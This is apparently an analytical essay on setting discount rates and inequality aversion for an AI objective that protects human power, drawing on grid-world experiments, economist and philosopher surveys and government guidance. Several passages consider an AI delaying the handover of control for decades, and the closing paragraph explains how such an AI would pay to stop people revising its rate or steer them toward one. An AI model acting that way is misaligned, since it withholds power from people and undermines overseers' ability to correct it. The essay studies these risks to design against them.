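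η does not remove the need for some limit, however. With δ = 0 and an endless future, the AI never hands over under either formula, since any single year of loss is small compared with an infinite series of gains. A finite future solves this. If humanity has exactly 1,000 years left and the pure rate is zero, the AI waits 495 years when it counts bits linearly and 46 years when η is 1.1.

Even 47 years would be hard to accept. Someone aged 30 at the start would be 77 before they had any choices, and many people would die without having had any. The formula allows this because it compares years rather than lives, and because the loss of a first bit, though heavily weighted, is still finite. One response is to give people 1 bit while they wait. If this does not slow the growth of the rest, repeating the calculation shows that the AI waits exactly ten years longer at every positive rate in the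 table, because people lose less by waiting. People would probably still prefer this arrangement, since they would always have some choice.

The risk that the AI fails before the handover often matters more than the pure rate. Suppose there is a 1% chance per year that the project collapses while the AI is in charge, leaving people at zero bits, and no such risk afterwards. The AI must multiply the value of a handover at T by the chance of getting there, so the risk adds to δ in both formulas. At a pure rate of 0.1%, the wait falls from 990 years to 81 with linear bits, and from 47 years to 17 with η = 1.1. An AI that was overconfident about its own reliability would keep control for far too long, and people would find this error hard to correct because they would have no power during the wait.

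The model also assumes that people cannot learn to use power by having it. If a society that governs itself for ten years gets better at it, some of the growth depends on an early handover, and the AI should wait less time than the table gives. The AI should wait longer if the project would be dangerous while unfinished. Both considerations belong in the AI's forecast rather than in the discount rate, because neither is about time as such.

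### Experiments that vary the horizon

Heitzig and Potham leave a closer study of γ_r and η to future research, so it is worth asking what experiments have found.

The most direct test of Heitzig and Potham's objective is the locked-door grid world in their 2025 paper. The robot succeeded in all five runs, which shows that the objective can produce a plan with several preparatory steps, even though the robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. The test provides no evidence about the effect of the discount rate, because every run used the same γ_r of 0.99.

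The set-up would also have made a poor test of the rate, which can change the robot's decision only if helping later means helping less now. The robot seems to have had no quicker way to help, so it gave up nothing by going for the key. Without one, a robot that always took the best action would fetch the key at any γ_r above zero.

An earlier experiment did vary how far ahead an assistant looked. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. They measured choice either by the number of places the leader could reach within n steps or by how unpredictable its position would be after n steps. The assistant then tried to maximise the discounted sum of the leader's choice over time. The look-ahead n,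 which they set to 1, 3 or 12 steps, resembles γ_h, since both control how far ahead a goal can be and still count towards present power. The assistant's discount factor, which they set to 0.1 or 0.7, corresponds to γ_r.

In one scenario, the leader wanted an apple on the far side of a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. With longer look-aheads and the higher discount factor, the assistant went to the switch and stayed there. With short look-aheads and the lower factor, it did nothing useful and the leader never reached the apple. Both measures of choice led to the same behaviour. All ten runs of each setting had the same outcome.

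In a second scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the back of a narrow dead end. The leader could get it without help if the assistant kept out of the way. With the higher discount factor, the assistant did so when its look-ahead was long, but stood in the entrance and blocked the leader when its look-ahead was short. The leader would have had few places to go next from inside the dead end, so the assistant preserved the leader's options by keeping the leader out.

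This is a small example of the save-and-never-spend problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues stopped the assistant from blocking the way by lengthening the look-ahead, without making the assistant less patient. Someone in a dead end has few options for the next step but can walk out within twelve steps, so under the longer measure, going in was no longer a serious loss. This suggests that, for the power objective, a high γ_r causes the most trouble when γ_h is low. The AI would then protect people's options far into the future but count only the options they could use almost immediately.

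A longer look-ahead did not help every method. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the same two scenarios with the empowerment measure from *AvE*, at every look-ahead from 1 to 12. The assistant using that measure opened the door only at look-aheads of 2 to 5 and stayed clear of the dead end only at 1 and 2, so only a look-ahead of 2 worked in both scenarios. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the measure, as implemented, mixed the assistant's own empowerment with the leader's. If so, looking further ahead gave the assistant more scope to pursue the wrong quantity.

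In a third test, how far ahead the assistant looked made little difference. The assistant received one unit of each of three resources per step and divided them between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of the three. When it shared them out at random, 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. With an assistant trained on the consumers' actual preferences, 8% failed. Assistants that maximised choice did about equally well, with failure rates of about 8% when they looked one step ahead and 7% to 8% when they looked three steps ahead. The lack of a clear advantage from looking further ahead is not surprising, because the consumers could hold only one unit of each resource at a time, so there was little to gain by building up a reserve.

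These experiments are small, and their discount factors are far from those a designer would consider for long-term plans. With a factor of 0.7, the weight on later choice halves in about two steps, and with 0.1 it falls by 90% in one step. The results show that an assistant can fail to help because it gives later choice too little weight to walk to a switch, but they don't show whether an AI with a yearly factor of 0.99 would build too much for people in 2100.

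A modest change to the grid world would test the trade-off itself. Suppose the human can reach 4 cells, and the robot can stand on a switch to open a side room that brings the total to 8. Alternatively, the robot can leave for ten steps to fetch a key that permanently raises the total to 16, while the human has only 4 cells to choose from. In bits, the first plan provides 3 at every step, and the second provides 2 for ten steps and 4 from then on. (This treats each cell as a certain goal and ignores the time it takes to walk there.)

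A robot that counts bits linearly should fetch the key if 2 + 2γ_r¹⁰ exceeds 3, which requires γ_r above 0.933. With η = 1.1, the ten lean steps count for more, and γ_r has to exceed 0.962. At 0.9 both robots should stay on the switch, and at 0.99 both should fetch the key. At 0.95 only the linear robot should fetch it, so one experiment could check the effects of both the rate and η. Putting the human's actual goal in the side room in some runs and behind the locked door in others would also show who gains and who loses when the robot fetches the key.

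## Which number to use, and who should choose it

Experiments can show how an AI behaves at a given discount factor, but not which factor it should have. That choice depends partly on the yearly chance of extinction and the future growth of human power. These are matters of fact, however hard they are to estimate, and belong in the AI's world model. The choice also depends on the pure rate δ and the inequality aversion η, which are value judgements. Measurement can't settle them, though a survey can show how far informed people agree.

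### What experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed economists about public projects whose effects last more than a century. In 2014 they approached 627 people who had published on discounting in leading journals, and used 197 of the replies. Among the 180 who gave a pure rate, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5% a year. A few answers as high as 8% raised the mean to 1.1%. About 38% chose a rate between 0 and 0.1%.

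In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers. They found only 46 with relevant publications. Of the 29 who replied, 14 gave a pure rate, with a median of 0.075%. At that rate, power a century away has a weight of 0.93, compared with 0.61 at the economists' median. Fourteen answers are too few to determine which rate to use, but they suggest that philosophers who study this question favour lower rates than the economists do.

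The two groups agree much more closely on the total rate. The median was 2% among economists and 2.4% among philosophers, and 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to ten of the eleven philosophers who answered. But this agreement depends on growth, which an AI protecting human power cannot take for granted. The median for θ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value, was 1 among economists and 1.25 among philosophers. If consumption grows by 1.7% a year, the economists' mean forecast, the Ramsey rule gives a total of 2.2% for both groups, using each group's medians for θ and pure time preference. If consumption shrinks by 1.7% a year instead, the total is −1.2% for the economists and −2.05% for the philosophers.

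The answers about θ also bear on η. If the number of goals people can attain is proportional to their resources, θ equals 1 + η. The economists' median θ then implies η = 0, which counts bits linearly, and the philosophers' median implies η = 0.25. Both are far below the 1.1 that Heitzig and Potham used in their grid world. Three philosophers gave a pure rate of zero with a θ of 2, which implies η = 1, close to the grid-world value.

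One philosopher recommended a θ of 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for all other effects. If people in 2100 consume four times as much as people today, a small loss to them counts an eighth as much as the same loss today with a θ of 1.5, and equally with a θ of 0. On this view, later people's wealth does not excuse wronging them. No single η can express this distinction, so a designer who accepts it would need a separate rule for wrongful harm.

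Some respondents seem to have included the risk of catastrophe in their pure rates of time preference. One economist suggested about 0.2% to reflect catastrophic risk, and one philosopher thought it reasonable to include existential risk in the discount rate. If an AI's world model already accounts for possible extinction, a designer who copies such answers counts that risk twice.

Working backwards from a total rate to a pure one would also be a mistake. When Drupp and colleagues applied the Ramsey rule to each economist's own values for its components, the resulting rates averaged 3.5%, but the rates the same economists recommended averaged 2.3%. Many had adjusted for things the rule leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of natural goods.

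### What governments use

The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* (February 2026) gives a plausible range of 0% to 1% for pure time preference and uses the midpoint, 0.5%. (It predates the announced cut in the total rate from 3.5% to 3%.) The policy research centre CETEx recommended that the Treasury set the pure rate to zero. The Treasury's 0.5% matches the economists' median, but this is weak confirmation because the Treasury relies on work by some of the same economists.

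The Treasury's separate 1% for catastrophic risk covers such things as natural disasters that disrupt a project, along with a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes. It is easily misread as an annual risk of extinction, which would give humanity a 63% chance of dying out within a century. An AI can include the risk of a flood destroying a power station in its forecast of what power stations will deliver, but that risk is no reason to give everyone's later power less weight.

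American agencies have relied more on market returns, which give a total rate and no separate figure for time. Nesje and colleagues describe how much the choice of rate mattered in the years up to 2023. In the first Trump administration's model, raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide to a seventh. New York State moved from 3% to 2% and raised its estimate from $40 to $125. The federal Environmental Protection Agency used a rate that starts at 2% and declines, and its estimate was $190. A designer can't get a value for δ from these rates, but they show how far a change of government can move a number that few voters have heard of.

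### Extinction risk as a yearly rate

Estimates of extinction risk usually cover a century. If the risk over a century is R, the constant yearly hazard that would produce it is

m = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/100)

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, which gives a hazard of 0.18% a year. This is higher than the risk of extinction alone because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their prospects. An AI that aims at human power should model those futures as survival with few options. The Stern Review's 0.1% a year corresponds to a risk of about 9.5% per century.

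Ord's figure covers only this century, so extending it further requires a separate forecast. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, power a thousand years from now would have a weight of 0.16. If the risk fell to a tenth of that after the first century, the weight would be 0.72. Both weights rest on judgements rather than measured frequencies, so a designer should give the AI a range of hazards to update as evidence arrives.

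The table shows which part of the objective each figure helps to set. The last column gives the weight that power a century from now would have if that figure were the only basis for discounting.

| Source | Yearly figure | What it informs | Weight after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesje and colleagues, median philosopher | 0.075% | Pure rate δ | 0.93 |
| Drupp and colleagues, median economist | 0.5% | Pure rate δ | 0.61 |
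| HM Treasury, time preference | 0.5% | Pure rate δ | 0.61 |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | Extinction hazard in the world model | 0.90 |
| Ord, all existential risks | 0.18% | Hazard, plus futures with little power | 0.83 |
| HM Treasury, catastrophic risk | 1% | Forecast of each project's benefits | 0.37 |

### A language model's own impatience

A designer who builds the AI on a language model could try to infer a rate by asking the model to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates. If the model rates £100 now and £110 in a year as equally good, the implied continuously compounded rate is 9.5%, but this may reflect interest, inflation or doubt about whether the later payment will arrive. The model also learned from text in which people mostly discuss their own money over their own lifetimes, so its answers provide little evidence about what anyone owes to people born in 2150.

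Even a clean measurement of a model's discount rate would be a poor justification for choosing that rate, because developers produced it through training and could change it. Such tests are useful for checking whether training worked. If the objective has a pure rate of 0.1% but the AI chooses as if the rate were 10%, something has gone wrong.

### How the two discount factors combine

A designer has to choose both γ_r and the human's discount factor γ_h, and the effect of each depends on the other. The reliability exponent ζ strengthens the effect of γ_h, because the measure raises each discounted chance of success to the power ζ before adding up the results.

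Heitzig and Potham defend ζ = 2 with an argument from symmetry. Suppose there are k possible outcomes. A person who can bring about any of them for certain has log₂ k bits. If a single outcome happens whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If chance picks one of the k outcomes and the person has no influence, they have (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham think that this complete lack of control should be as far below zero as complete control is above it, which requires ζ = 2.

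Setting ζ to 2 doubles the rate at which delay reduces power, although that argument has nothing to do with time. If every goal takes d steps longer to attain, a person loses ζ × d × log₂(1/γ_h) bits. With γ_h = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps reduces power by 2 × 100 × 0.0145 = 2.9 bits. Someone with 1,024 immediate goals has 10 bits, but would have 7.1 if each goal took 100 steps. A designer who wants a goal's contribution to fall by 1% per step should therefore set γ_h to about 0.995.

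The AI's own discount, γ_r, applies on top of this. Suppose that 100 steps from now, a person will be able to attain a goal after another 100 steps. If γ_h and γ_r are both 0.99, γ_h and ζ reduce the goal's contribution at that time to 0.134. γ_r then multiplies this by 0.366, so the goal contributes 0.049 to today's calculation.

However, the objective counts power at every step, so a lasting option counts repeatedly for as long as a person has it. Even a one-time opportunity counts at each step from which the person can anticipate it. Suppose a new opportunity adds a small amount to a person's power, which is otherwise constant. With both discount factors at 0.99, an opportunity 100 steps away has 23 times the total weight of one at the next step. The weight peaks at 25 times for an opportunity 69 steps away and falls to 0.66 times for one 500 steps away. Two discount factors below 1 can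 therefore make an AI favour opportunities in the middle distance over immediate ones.

This affects how long people might have to wait for power. In the earlier handover example, people received 1 + 0.1T bits after waiting T years, and the model treated their power as zero until then. But if the AI commits today to a date, Heitzig and Potham's measure already counts the promised goals as part of people's present power. With a yearly γ_h of 0.99, another year of waiting adds 0.1 bits and discounting removes only 0.029, so even an AI with γ_r = 0 would choose the latest possible date. If the person also has a 3% chance of dying each year, the loss rises to 0.117 bits and the AI prefers an early date. A designer who worries about an AI that keeps people waiting should examine γ_h too, and make sure the world model includes ordinary mortality.

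### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham's confirmation example shows how sensitive an AI's behavior can be to the details of γ_h. As before, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, γ_h is 0.99 and γ_r is 0. Each command or confirmation takes one step, and if the answers disagree, the person starts a new round.

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham discounted only the rounds that failed. If the person succeeded in the first round, the goal counted in full, however many confirmations that round contained. In the 2026 version, they also discount the successful round. With k answers per round and n failed rounds, the exponent of γ_h changes from kn to k(n + 1). The table gives the discounted chance that the person gets what they want:

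| Confirmations after the command | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| One | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| Three | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The AI does best by asking for confirmation twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version. The later version seems right, since a person who answers three questions has waited whether or not they made a mistake. But the margins are so small that, in the 2026 version, raising γ_h from 0.99 to 0.994 is enough to make two confirmations better than one.

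### A rate per year, not per step

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step, so a designer should choose a rate per unit of calendar time and derive the factor from it. For a yearly rate δ and steps that last Δ years, the factor per step is e^(−δΔ).

If the discount factor is set per planning step, a technical change can alter the AI's values without anyone deciding to alter them. Suppose an AI plans in steps of one day with a factor of 0.9999, which amounts to 0.96 a year. If an upgrade lets it plan in steps of one hour and nobody adjusts the factor, the yearly factor falls to 0.42, so the AI gives next year less than half the weight of this year.

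An AI may also use steps of different lengths, planning the next day second by second and the next decade month by month. Because the formula for L adds one term per step, a day divided into seconds would contribute 86,400 terms and a whole month only one, even if the discount factors are correct. To prevent this, the designer should multiply each step's powerlessness by the step's length, so that the weight of a period doesn't depend on how finely the AI divides it.

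The same conversion applies to γ_h, and it shows that the confirmation example leaves out how repeated questions affect people. If each answer takes one second and γ_h is 0.99 per year, the delay causes almost no discounting. The 2026 formula then makes the AI ask for nine confirmations of every command, which takes a person with a 10% error rate about 29 seconds on average. People would hate this because questions use up their attention, and those who face too many may start answering carelessly or give up. These effects have little to do with discounting the future, so the designer should put them into the model of human behaviour instead of lowering γ_h until the AI stops asking.

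### Who should choose

Designers will choose the rate by default, because the software can't run without one. They are also best placed to notice that ζ doubles the effect of γ_h or that an upgrade has changed the length of a step. But this expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much the people of 2150 matter. Similarly, Nesje says in the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* that many economists recognise the ethical side of such questions but are not always the best people to answer them. A company that sells an AI also has a commercial reason to prefer a high rate, because its customers are alive now.

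Drupp and colleagues report that many writers want a more democratic approach to public discount rates, while others want specialists to have an active role. Voters live with an AI's decisions and can remove a government that gets them wrong, which gives their choice an authority that no panel of experts has. But most of the people a low rate would protect have not been born, so they cannot vote. Voters may also find it hard to judge between 0.1% and 1%. They could more easily compare consequences, such as waiting 47 years or 18 years for a handover of power.

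Britain's recent review combines the two approaches. HM Treasury (2025) commissioned independent experts after several groups raised concerns about its method, and published their conclusions in June 2026. An elected government then made the decision. This seems a reasonable model for setting the rate in a public AI system, because people can see the reasons and challenge them, though it still gives future people no say.

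Letting each user choose makes sense for decisions that affect only that user. Some people want to save for old age and others would rather travel while young, and an AI that overruled either group would reduce the control it was supposed to protect. Heitzig and Potham's alternative objective, which first combines each person's power across their lifetime, could give every user a separate discount factor. But an impatient user can use up a forest or a water supply that others need, and users' individual settings can't represent people born later.

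Trustees could speak for those people. A trustee for a child usually has to guess what the child will want as an adult, but a trustee under the power objective would only need to protect the range of things later people can do. However, trustees would be hard to hold accountable, because the people they represent cannot correct or dismiss them. Trustees who took their duty seriously might also demand very large sacrifices. In the earlier growth model, people invest 48% of their income when the return is 5%, η = 1.1 and there is no pure discounting. Giving trustees a veto over permanent losses would be safer than letting them set the rate for every decision.

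A designer could also use several rates, counting each in proportion to how plausible it seems. As with an uncertain hazard, the AI would average the weights that the rates give to future power, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose it treated the 180 economists' answers as equally plausible. The 38% who chose 0.1% or less would alone keep the weight of power a thousand years from now at 0.14 or higher, compared with 0.007 at the median rate. This approach prevents a narrow majority from deciding everything, but in the long run the lowest rates largely determine the average.

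The patient views also gain influence, less visibly, from how the views are scaled. Suppose the AI divides its confidence equally between rates of 1% and 0.1%, and compares a benefit this year with a smaller gain in every year from now on. The permanent gain is worth 100 times its yearly amount at 1% and 1,000 times at 0.1%, so the average is 550. If the designer instead scales each view so that its weights add up to the same total, the permanent gain is worth only 182 times its yearly amount. Neither method is neutral, and the designer has to choose one before averaging.

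People may often not need to settle on a single rate. The AI could calculate its plan at several rates within a range that most people find defensible, such as the Treasury's 0% to 1%, and ask people to decide only where the rate changes the plan. In the choice between one bit now and a tenth of a bit in every year from the tenth onwards, building for later is better at every rate below 5.8%, so the choice is the same across that range. The date of a handover does change within the range, and people should decide it openly.

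Whoever sets the rate will probably want to revise it, and the AI may have a reason to object. In the earlier comparison of three paths, an AI with γ_r = 0.5 scored the falling path at 1.42 bits and the steady path at 1.19. If people raised its γ_r to 0.9, it would choose the steady path, which is 0.23 bits worse by its current standard, so it would give up almost that much to prevent the change. Making the AI's objective follow whatever rate people choose would remove this motive but create another, since the AI could then gain by steering them towards a rate that is easy to satisfy. A designer should therefore keep the rate out of the AI's control and prevent the AI from planning to influence the people who set it.
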